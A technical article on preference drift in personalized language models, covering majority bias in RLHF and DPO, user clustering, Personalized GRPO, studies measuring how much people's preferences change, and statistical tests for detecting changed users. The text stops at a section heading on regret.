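# Preference drift in personalized language models: re-clustering users and continual updating

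## How personalized training comes to rely on fixed user groups

A personalized language model adjusts its answers to the person using it. Two people who ask the same question about mortgages may get answers that differ in length, tone or technical depth, because the model has some information about what each person wants. Few users individually give enough feedback to train a model, so developers often sort users into preference groups and train on each group's pooled feedback, treating its members as if they had the same preferences. A group label records which group a user belongs to.

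Preference drift is a lasting change in what a user or group of users wants from a model, as opposed to variation with mood, task or context. Drift after training can leave a user with an outdated group label, or a group with a model that no longer suits it. Researchers discuss two remedies. Re-clustering at test time reassigns users to groups, or redraws the groups, based on recent behaviour while the model is in use. Continual updating repeatedly changes the model's weights, or its stored record of the user, as new interactions arrive. Both address a dependence on groups that arises during training, which developers accepted for good reasons.

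### How preference training works

Preference training turns people's judgments of answers into a reward, a score for how well an answer suits a user. It then makes the model more likely to give answers with high rewards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to pick the better of two answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. Its reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to produce an answer than the starting model was.

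Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

This formula has no term for the person. When people disagree in their comparisons, the best-fitting rewards reproduce the overall split. If a share $p$ of them prefers $y$, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

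### Why one reward for everybody favours the majority

A model that merely mirrored the split would be tolerable. The trouble comes in the next step, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove. Write $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point $\pi_{ref}$. For two competing answers, the model that best satisfies the RLHF or DPO objective then produces $y$ with probability

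$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the population's shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80 out of 100 people prefer one answer, the starting model favours neither, and $\beta = 0.1$, odds of four to one become $4^{10}$ to one, or about a million to one. The model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. A real training run need not reach this mathematical optimum, but it pushes the model toward the majority's answer.

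Experiments with simulated users show the same tilt one step earlier, in the reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences and trained one reward model on the combined data. When the groups were equally represented, the model predicted one group's choices 70.4 percent of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy for it fell to 48.8 percent, slightly below chance, and at ten to one it was 42 percent. Accuracy for the majority stayed near 72 percent. *MaxMin-RLHF* also proves a lower bound on how badly a single reward must serve a group. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences move further from everyone else's, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove it.

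Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that a single reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating each of the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but much worse for the students who need the grant. They call income "hidden context" in this example because it affects the feedback but is never given to the reward model as input.

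Favoring the majority's preferences can be reasonable. Raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and much of that disagreement may come from carelessness or chance. Slocum and colleagues grant that some overweighting of the majority cancels such noise, as a vote would. The case for overweighting therefore depends on whether disagreement is error or a real difference between people, and standard reward models distinguish the two poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these models score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree, even if training includes every annotator's label and not just the majority vote.

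### Why developers group users

Training a separate model for each person would avoid the averaging, but each person provides little data and training so many models is expensive. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies. After the paper excluded the users with the fewest dialogues, 1,287 people remained, with an average of six dialogues each. Half of each person's data was used for testing, which left about three dialogues per person for training.

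Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARD* that keeping separate weights for every user takes a lot of storage as the number of users grows, and that each new user usually requires more training. Their system instead converts each user's past writing into a vector, assigns the user to the nearest of several clusters, and trains one adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed base model) for each cluster. A short vector for each user then adjusts the cluster's output toward that person's style.

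Developers can also obtain groups in several other ways. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refit each model on its new members, and repeat. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, this method placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, group users whose feedback calls for compatible weight changes, so that scarce data from one user can help another with less interference. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that group labels are available during training, and further fine-tunes a majority-leaning reward model on data from the minority.

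These are mostly research systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that developers have not yet applied methods for plural preferences to broadly available models. The research systems all rely on the assumption that users resemble one another in lasting ways. The differences that remain between users after clustering can also be treated as lasting, and Song and colleagues call them "stable individual differences".

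### Personalized GRPO

Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), which researchers at Apple published in March 2026, makes the reliance on groups unusually easy to see, because the group appears in the training formula itself. Wang, Peters and colleagues, in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. In GRPO the model draws several answers to one prompt, and training compares them with one another. (The "group" in the method's name is this set of sampled answers and has nothing to do with groups of people.) If the $G$ sampled answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

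$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. P-GRPO keeps the rewards and changes what it compares them with:

$$A_i^{p} = \frac{r_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards recorded so far for the user's preference group $p$. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The program stores three numbers per group and updates them with each new reward, after a warm-up period with too few rewards for a reliable estimate.

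Suppose three sampled answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. GRPO discourages the first and encourages the last, regardless of who asked. If the user belongs to a group that is hard to please, with a running mean reward $\mu_p$ of 0.2 and a deviation $\sigma_p$ of 0.1, the P-GRPO advantages are 0, 1 and 2. No answer scores below the group's mean, and the best one is strongly encouraged. In general, the P-GRPO advantage is the GRPO advantage times $s/\sigma_p$, plus $(m - \mu_p)/\sigma_p$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of the sampled answers' rewards. Both terms depend on the user's group label, so a wrong label means the rewards are compared with the wrong baseline.

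Wang and colleagues motivate the change with an example in which rewards are pass or fail and three preference groups' answers pass 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. The average size of the GRPO advantage, roughly the strength of the training signal, is then 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60, so it is strongest for the middle group. But P-GRPO gives the same values if every prompt within a preference group has the same pass rate, because its running mean and standard deviation settle at the values GRPO would find in a large enough sample. The methods differ when a prompt is unusually easy or hard for its group, or when all the sampled answers earn the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. The case for P-GRPO therefore has to rest mainly on its experiments.

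P-GRPO assumes that the groups have distinct preferences, that their reward distributions can be told apart, and that every training example has a group label. If either of the first two assumptions fails, the effect may be fairly harmless, since according to the paper's analysis P-GRPO approaches ordinary GRPO when groups overlap heavily. The need for labels matters more for drift, and what it involves depends on how the experimenters created them.

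For MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, the user groups were based on age band, sex and occupation. K-means, an algorithm that sorts points around a chosen number $k$ of centres, divided the users into ten groups. The model then received a one-line description of a user and a list of recently watched films, and had to pick the next film from four candidates. A label based on these demographic traits cannot reflect a change in taste. A viewer who gives up horror for documentaries keeps the same label as long as his age band and job stay the same, and a programmer who becomes a teacher may get a new label even if her taste in films hasn't changed.

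The Goodreads book reviews came without user profiles, so each review's star rating served as its group label. One reader's five-star and two-star reviews therefore belong to different preference groups, even if she wrote them on the same day. These groups sort reviews by sentiment and hardly describe people. Only KGRec, the music dataset, had labels based on users' own behaviour, which came from running K-means on descriptions of the songs they had listened to. Rerunning that clustering later could put users in different groups.

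On MovieLens, P-GRPO reached an accuracy of 75.66%, compared with 71.90% for GRPO, and the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. In another comparison in the same paper, also with four candidate films, the two methods scored 65.77% and 63.79%, so a fair estimate of the gain is two to four points. P-GRPO still scored 72.99% with all users in one group, so about one point of the nearly four-point gain comes from replacing the sampled answers' own mean with a running one, rather than from grouping users. The narrower gap between groups is weaker evidence, because the gap varied widely with the number of groups, from 6.9 points with twenty groups to 26.9 with fifty.

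The gains in written text were smaller and less consistent. For the larger of two models on Goodreads, word overlap with the real review (the ROUGE-1 score) rose from 0.6076 to 0.6138, while a related measure of longer matching sequences fell slightly. Language models used as judges preferred P-GRPO's reviews in 67 to 75 percent of pairs, but its song descriptions in only 50 to 56 percent. These results and the paper's tests with scrambled labels suggest that group labels help when they are informative.

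Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes preference groups "can be meaningfully partitioned and remain unchanged over time". None of their experiments includes a user whose preferences change. They write that preferences may evolve in practice, "requiring test-time clustering strategies or continual learning mechanisms". They add that failing to handle drift could disadvantage users whose needs change, and they recommend letting users see and correct their assigned group.

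### Four kinds of change

"Preferences may evolve" covers several situations that call for different responses.

- A user moves to another existing group. A beginner in programming wants every line of code explained, and a year later she wants only the code. Beginners and experienced programmers each still want what they wanted before, and only her label is outdated.
- A whole group shifts. Students who used to like full worked solutions start asking for hints, because their university has switched to oral exams. Their labels still put the right people together, but whatever the model learned about the group describes its old wishes.
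- A new group appears. Home cooks buy air fryers and want every recipe rewritten for one. Nobody wanted this when the developers drew the groups, so no existing label fits.
- The context changes and the user does not. A man who likes long explanations asks for one line because his train leaves in four minutes. The next evening he wants long explanations again.

A new label is enough for the programmer. It wouldn't help the students, because their preferences have all changed together, so they need new weights or new reward statistics. The cooks need redrawn groups, and then training for the resulting group. The man with the train needs an answer that fits his immediate situation. His current label is correct, so moving him to the group that likes short answers would mislabel him.

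The literature does not always separate lasting influences on preferences from passing ones. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that reward models trained on a fixed dataset miss how preferences shift with expertise, urgency and emotional state. All three do affect preferences, but expertise usually lasts, while urgency passes. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise treat both the annotator's identity and the day of the week as hidden context. A system that tries to follow its users' preferences has to distinguish the two kinds of influence, though the distinction hardly matters for a model that averages over everybody, since it ignores both.

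At first, a developer has little evidence for telling the four situations apart, because a user who rejects an answer looks much the same in all of them. The developer has to check whether the new behaviour persists, whether other members of the group are moving in the same direction, and whether any existing group would explain the behaviour better. With six dialogues per person, as in PRISM, the first check alone could use up most of the data.

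### Outdated labels in serving and in training

The harm from an outdated label depends on where the system uses it. Song and colleagues' system uses the label to select the adapter that generates the reply, so someone who has changed groups gets text from the wrong adapter. The personal vector may reduce this harm, since in their test on news headlines, removing the vector lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.218 to 0.148, while removing the cluster adapter lowered it only to 0.207. However, human judges found the adapter more useful than it appears from ROUGE-1, and the vector also comes from the user's past writing, so it can be out of date at the same time as the label. The harm is limited to that user and ends once the label is corrected.

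P-GRPO uses a user's group label to select a baseline during training. Once deployed, its MovieLens model uses the user's description and recent films, not the baseline, so a label that becomes outdated then does no harm through the baseline until training resumes. Training then compares the changed user's rewards with the wrong group's reward record and adds them to that record, which changes the baseline for everyone else in the group. The resulting updates go into weights that all users share, and correcting the label later does not undo them. Continual updating with old labels can therefore affect users whose preferences never changed.

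## How much people's preferences change, measured over time

The harm from outdated labels depends on how often users' preferences change, and measuring that requires testing the same people repeatedly. Two measurements are not quite enough, because a woman who picks detailed answers in March and short ones in May may have changed her preference, or she may never have cared much and picked differently by chance. A study of drift therefore also has to measure how much people's answers vary when their preferences haven't changed.

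### A 13-week survey of everyday preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring change directly. It is mainly a test of whether language models notice that a simulated user's preferences have changed. To make the simulated users change about as often as real people do, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks.

In every survey, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were about concrete things, such as food or daily rhythms, and others were about values, such as taking risks or making personal sacrifices to help people. Participants also described something new they were planning to do in the next two weeks. They picked six preferences that this experience could change and gave each one a rating. In the following survey, they rated the same six again and said whether the plan had gone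 ahead. The released data contain 83,024 ratings.

In 470 cases the event had happened or was under way, and the participant had given all six ratings both times. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is the distance from neutral to the top of the scale. This was true of 17.5 percent of events (95 percent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9), and the average change in the ratings that moved was 3.64 points.

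The share of events that qualify falls from 69.6 percent with a threshold of one point to 45.7 percent with two points and 6.6 percent with four. The rule's "two to five" range matches the number of linked preferences the simulator changes at a time. It excludes events that reversed a single taste or moved all six. The 17.5 percent is a reasonable setting for a simulator, but it isn't a natural rate at which people change.

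The figure probably overstates the chance that any given preference changes in a fortnight, because participants picked the six that they thought the event might affect. Having just named them, they may also have felt inclined to report an effect. But experiences that people can plan two weeks ahead are probably milder than some of the simulated events, such as a restaurant fire.

The participants were unusual as well. About 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training, 80 percent were single, and all but one were between 18 and 39. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews psychological research suggesting that people reorganize what they care about as their roles and time horizons change, so a retired couple's preferences might well change at a different rate.

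Some ratings would have moved by three points without any event, and the biggest gap is that Li and colleagues do not report how many. They could estimate this from their data, since participants also rated preferences tied to events they then cancelled or postponed, but the published estimate leaves those cases out.

A rough calculation shows how much noise it would take to produce the result. Suppose that each rating has a probability $q$ of moving by three or more points for no reason, independently of the others. The chance that between two and five of the six do so is

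$$1-(1-q)^6-6q(1-q)^5-q^6$$

This reaches 17.5 percent when $q$ is about 0.13, so noise alone could explain the headline figure if about one rating in eight jumps that far on a plain retest. That would be a lot of noise, but it is possible for people filling in a long questionnaire. In the events that qualified, however, 2.61 ratings moved on average, whereas independent noise at this level would give about 2.2. Ratings tended to move together, as they would if one experience had changed several related tastes. They would also move together if a few participants answered carelessly, so this is suggestive evidence at best against the pure-noise explanation.

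The 17.5 percent figure also doesn't show whether the changes lasted, because it reflects only the first follow-up, at two weeks. Later surveys kept asking about the preferences tied to earlier events, so other researchers can check whether the ratings moved back.

Participants also forecast their own ratings for the later surveys. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate these forecasts were, but they name a hypothesis to test, which economists call projection bias. It holds that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they actually do. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) provides some related evidence from software that helps people change their habits and lets them choose how demanding it should be. Users weakened their regimen over time while expecting to strengthen it again soon. This may be due more to self-control than to taste, but it is still a reason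 to ask users what they want now, and to ask again later, instead of relying on their forecasts.

### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Other researchers have measured the noise by repeating the same questions within days, when lasting change is unlikely. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to spot.

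When nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, people almost never contradicted themselves. In the second study, which had 82 participants, about 1 percent or fewer of the answers in these cases differed from a person's usual choice. In controversial cases, 10 to 18 percent of answers differed across the two studies, and the rate varied widely between people. Answers were less stable when participants found the decision harder or took longer over it.

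Judgments of AI answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

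The sample of ten people is tiny, and the margin of error on the 68 percent is about 11 points either way, even before accounting for each person contributing several comparisons. As a rough comparison, based on the averages and spreads in the second study, two answers by the same person to a controversial kidney case would agree about 80 percent of the time.

The retest figure still gives a sense of how hard it is for a developer to tell real change from noise. Suppose, as a simple model, that each person has a fixed preference for each pair of answers and chooses against it with probability $e$. Two choices then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. If one preference in ten truly reversed between the two sessions, only about one in five of the choices that differed the second time would reflect a real reversal, and the rest would be noise. One rejected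 answer is therefore weak evidence that a user's preferences have changed.

The researchers left out the "slightly better" judgments when they trained and tested their reward model because those judgments were so inconsistent. That makes sense for modeling what people like today, but it makes drift harder to track, since a fading preference will probably pass through a stage where the user finds the old kind of answer only slightly better. The review in *Constructive Alignment* reports that people's own choices reshape their preferences most often when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. The preferences that are hardest to measure may therefore be among the most likely to change.

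Some of the inconsistency in people's ratings is unrelated to what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest, more pessimistically, that inconsistent ratings sometimes reflect the lack of any preference, rather than noise obscuring one. They draw on survey research about "non-attitudes", the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In two datasets of human ratings, including PRISM, they found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so averaging would not simply cancel it. Excluding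 the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

They propose several signs of a genuine preference, including stability over time, consistency across different wordings, and success in predicting what the person actually chooses. Stability is a difficult test to use when studying drift, because a genuine preference that has changed also fails it. Distinguishing a changed preference from no preference requires repeated measurements within each period. Someone whose preference has drifted might consistently give one answer in March and another in May, while someone with no preference would answer inconsistently in both months. Boerstler and colleagues included such repeats in their second study, showing each of the six pairs twice per session.

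### What people wrote and reviewed over time

Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to describe their own tastes. Designers of recommender systems have used such records for years. Yehuda Koren's 2009 paper *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* is an early example that models drift from dated Netflix film ratings. The records have since become very large. *HORIZON*, a benchmark unrelated to HorizonBench, uses Amazon reviews from 54 million people to test how well models predict behaviour as preferences shift.

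For language models, the closest equivalent is an analysis in *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which presents a method for continually updating a user's adapter. Before testing the method, Kim and Kim checked whether their users' writing changed over time. They took scientific abstracts by 100 people and Amazon reviews by 100 people, and divided each person's texts into five consecutive periods. They compared the first period with the second and with the last. Their baseline was the random variation within the same person's texts, ignoring dates.

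They used several measures of difference. For overall meaning, software converts each text into a vector and averages the vectors in each period. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is zero when they point the same way. For words, Kim and Kim used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies in the two periods and $M$ is their average, it is

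$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

This measure is zero when both periods use words in the same proportions. They applied it to keywords to measure change in topic, to pairs of adjacent words to measure change in content, and to function words such as "the" and "of" to measure change in style. For reviews, they also used it to compare the distribution of star ratings. For sentiment, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one period would have to shift to match those in the other.

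| What changed | Random variation | First vs second period | First vs last period | Last column of distances relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts: overall meaning | 0.039 | 0.104 | 0.278 | 7.1 times |
| Abstracts: keywords | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.338 | 1.9 times |
| Abstracts: word pairs | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 2.0 times |
| Abstracts: function words | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 2.8 times |
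| Reviews: overall meaning | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 4.1 times |
| Reviews: word pairs | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 2.4 times |
| Reviews: sentiment | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.178 | 2.2 times |
| Reviews: star ratings | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 2.7 times |
| Reviews: function words | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 4.3 times |

Unlike the 13-week survey, this analysis has a noise baseline, and every measure exceeds it. The differences are also larger after four periods than after one, as gradual change would produce. It seems safe to conclude that these people's writing changed.

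These measurements don't show whether their preferences changed. A chemist who moves from batteries to solar cells will use new keywords, and the meaning of her abstracts will shift a lot, but she may still want the same things from a writing assistant, such as short sentences and the main result first. The largest ratio in the table, 7.1, is for the meaning of abstracts, where a change of topic would show up. Function words reflect personal style more closely, and the difference for them grew from 0.002 to 0.007, which is small in absolute terms.

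Even a change in a researcher's writing style may come from new co-authors. Kim and Kim kept only people with more than 500 publications, and hardly anyone with that many papers writes every abstract alone. The reviewers, who each had more than 300 reviews, probably wrote their own texts, and a star rating does express a judgment. But someone who switches from reviewing novels to reviewing phone chargers may give different ratings while applying the same standards. Kim and Kim present the figures as evidence that the data change over time, "without assuming that every temporal difference directly represents a preference change", and they list abrupt changes of topic as a source of "false drift" that could mislead their method.

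### Judgments of chatbots over repeated use

A few studies follow people while they use a chatbot, but none isolates changes in which answers they prefer. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated the chatbot as more competent and useful from session to session, and felt closer to it. Rising scores can mislead a system that tracks average rewards, as P-GRPO does. If a user starts rating every answer higher by the same amount, her rewards rise, but her choice between any two answers stays the same. Comparisons between answers are therefore a safer way to measure preference change than ratings.

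In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the shift may reflect recency rather than a lasting change, a limitation noted in the paper. The experiments also measured whom people wanted to talk to, not what they wanted the AI's answers to be like.

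Logs of actual choices also exist, but they tend to be short for each person. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of story games in which an AI writes the branches. Each player has a persistent identifier and the choices are in order, as a study of drift requires, but the average is only about five choices per player. If the noise is anywhere near the level in the three-day retest, five choices could not show much about how one player changed.

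*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals shift over months of use and that most methods for evaluating and training language models ignore this. The argument is plausible, but no study seems to have measured the shift directly by having the same people choose between the same AI answers for months, with repeats in every round to estimate the noise. Li and colleagues therefore had to assume a rate of change for their simulated users. After a life event, these users change how they want an assistant to comfort them about as often as the survey's participants changed their everyday tastes.

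## What theory says about outdated groups and detecting change

Nobody knows how often people's preferences for AI answers change, but researchers can calculate how a change would affect training and how much feedback a developer would need to detect it.

### An outdated label in further training

P-GRPO compares each reward with the past average for the user's preference group. Wang and colleagues did not test it on users whose preferences change, but its equations can be applied to an example with invented numbers. Suppose a user's old group has a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Her preferences now match those of a group with a mean of 0.4 and the same standard deviation, but she is still labeled as a member of the old group. The model generates two answers to her prompt, which earn rewards of 0.3 and 0.5.

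| What training compares the rewards with | Advantage of the worse answer (0.3) | Advantage of the better answer (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Her new group's record | −1 | +1 |
| Her old group's record | −5 | −3 |
| Each other, as in ordinary GRPO | −1 | +1 |

With the right baseline, training encourages the better answer. With the outdated one, it discourages both. Ordinary GRPO has no labels, so the change does not affect it. (Its values are ±1 if the deviation is calculated over just these two answers, and about ±0.71 with the usual correction for small samples.)

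The outdated label lowers both advantages by 4, which is the gap between the two groups' means divided by the deviation. Wang and colleagues call this part of the formula a progress signal, because it raises advantages when the sampled answers beat the group's historical average and lowers them when they fall short. Here the signal is false, because the advantages fell when the user left the old group, not because the model became worse at serving it. If she had moved to a group that is easier to please, even the worse answers sampled for her would get positive advantages.

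The harm is smaller on average than the table suggests. Shifting the advantage of every possible answer by the same amount $b$ has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all answers must still add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

With enough sampled answers, the model would therefore still learn that 0.5 is better than 0.3. But the updates become much noisier, because the average squared advantage rises from 1 to 17. Averaging out the noise would take roughly 17 times as many samples.

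The cancellation is also incomplete because P-GRPO, like the original GRPO, divides each answer's contribution by its length. When every advantage is strongly negative, each word of a short answer gets a larger penalty than each word of a long one. An outdated baseline that is too high therefore pushes the model toward longer answers, whatever the user wants. GRPO guards against large updates by clipping, which limits how far an answer's probability can move but not the size of its advantage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of new to old probabilities stayed between 0.95 and 1.05, so clipping almost never applied.

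### A group that shifts as a whole

When a whole group changes together, the labels are still correct but the group's reward record is out of date. P-GRPO gives every past reward equal weight, so the mean of a long record changes slowly. After 10,000 rewards averaging 0.8 and 1,000 new ones averaging 0.4, the running mean is 0.764. An answer that earns 0.5 is now better than the group's average, but it gets a positive advantage only after the running mean falls below 0.5, which takes 30,000 new rewards in total. The number needed is proportional to the number of old rewards.

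The running deviation is also misleading, because the record mixes two levels of reward. With 10,000 rewards from each period, the deviation is 0.22 instead of 0.1. The larger deviation makes the negative advantages less extreme, but also shrinks the difference between the advantages of the 0.3 and 0.5 answers from 2 to 0.9.

Developers can give old rewards less weight, but this makes the average noisier. Alternatively, they can test for a change in preferences and start a new record from the point where it happened.

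### One test for changed users and similar users

The theory of such tests comes mostly from research on bandit problems, in which a learning program repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. It has to try unfamiliar options to learn about them, but it earns less reward when it makes a bad choice. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

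Li, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits*, study a bandit problem with many users whose preferences can change. Each option has a vector $x$ of features, and each user has a vector $\theta$ that lists how much they value each feature. The expected reward is $x^\top\theta$, and the observed reward adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the features of an answer were its length and technical depth, a user with $\theta=(-0.6,\,0.3)$ would like short, fairly technical answers. Each user's $\theta$ stays constant for a while and then jumps to another value. Users with the same $\theta$ form a group for as long as they share it. The program has no information about the groups or the times of the jumps.

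Earlier researchers had mostly treated detecting changes in preferences and grouping users as separate problems. They detected changes by comparing a user's recent feedback with her older feedback, and found groups by comparing different users' feedback. Li, Wu and Wang observe that both comparisons are the same test of whether a single preference vector could have produced two sets of observations.

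Their test fits one vector to each set, $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$, and a third, $\hat\theta_{12}$, to both sets together. It then measures how far the joint fit's predictions are from those of the separate fits:

$$s=\frac{\|X_1(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_{12})\|^2+\|X_2(\hat\theta_2-\hat\theta_{12})\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The rows of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the feature vectors of the options in each set. If the preferences are the same, the joint fit predicts almost as well as the separate ones and $s$ is small. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the program classifies the preferences as different.

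When the preferences are the same, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can choose the threshold that gives any desired rate of false alarms. The rate of missed changes is harder to control because it also depends on how big the change is, how noisy the feedback is, and how well the observations cover the features. For example, if a user has only compared answers that differ in length, no threshold will reveal that she now wants a warmer tone, because her feedback contains no information about tone.

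### Late detection and false alarms

The test is easiest to follow when a preference is just an average rating. For $n_1$ old ratings with mean $m_1$ and $n_2$ new ratings with mean $m_2$, the formula becomes

$$s=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a user's 100 old ratings average 0.8, her new ones average 0.4, and the noise $\sigma$ is 0.5. With six new ratings, $s$ is 3.62, below the 3.84 threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate. With seven, $s$ is 4.19, which exceeds the threshold.

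Seven is an optimistic answer, because a handful of noisy ratings will rarely average exactly 0.4. If that is the true new average, seven ratings detect the change only about 53 percent of the time, and it takes 14 to detect it 80 percent of the time. Meanwhile, testing a million users whose preferences have not changed produces about 50,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces these but delays detection:

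| False-alarm rate | Threshold | False alarms per million unchanged users | New ratings needed if they average exactly 0.4 | New ratings needed for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.84 | 50,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 percent | 6.63 | 10,000 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.1 percent | 10.83 | 1,000 | 21 | 37 |

The best threshold depends on how common change is. If 1 percent of a million users have changed, a test at the 5 percent threshold with 14 new ratings per user flags about 8,000 of them, but it also flags 49,500 users who have not changed, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. At the 0.1 percent threshold, with 37 new ratings per user, about eight in nine alarms are correct.

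Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tested every user weekly at the 5 percent level, and the results were independent, a user whose preferences hadn't changed would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

A missed change leaves the user with answers that suit her old preferences, while a false alarm makes the system discard or set aside feedback that is still valid. When each person has only a few dialogues, losing valid feedback could do more harm.

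### How DyClu combines detection and grouping

Li, Wu and Wang built the test into an algorithm called Dynamic Clustering of Bandits, or DyClu. For each user, it stores the observations collected since that user's last detected change. At each interaction it does the following:

1. It pools the user's stored observations with those of every similar record, meaning every record for which the test finds no difference. These include other users' records and old records that DyClu has archived, including the user's own.
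2. It estimates a preference vector from the pooled data and picks the option with the highest predicted reward, plus a bonus for options it knows little about.
3. It observes the reward and tests whether this single observation fits the user's current record. If it fits, DyClu adds it. If not, DyClu leaves it out and counts a rejection.
4. If rejections make up too large a share of the most recent observations, DyClu concludes that the user has changed. It archives her record and starts an empty one.
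5. It runs the test against all other records again to update the list of similar ones.

Leaving out observations that don't fit keeps a changed user's feedback from distorting the old record, whereas P-GRPO adds every reward to the record for the user's label. Archiving helps when people return to earlier preferences. Someone who wants detailed explanations every autumn, when her course starts, doesn't have to teach the system again each year.

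When DyClu detects a change and restarts a user's record, the empty record doesn't conflict with anyone else's, so DyClu groups her with all other users. For a short time, her recommendations are based on one average for all users, which grouping was meant to avoid.

DyClu's detector is also less sensitive than the direct test on several new ratings. In the rating example, the chance of rejecting a single rating rises only from 5 percent before the change to about 12.5 percent after it. The paper's formula would require a window of about 1,060 ratings to guarantee detection with 95 percent probability, while the direct test needs about 14 for a fair chance of detecting the change. The formula's guarantee covers the worst case, so the algorithm would often react sooner.

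### What drift adds to regret

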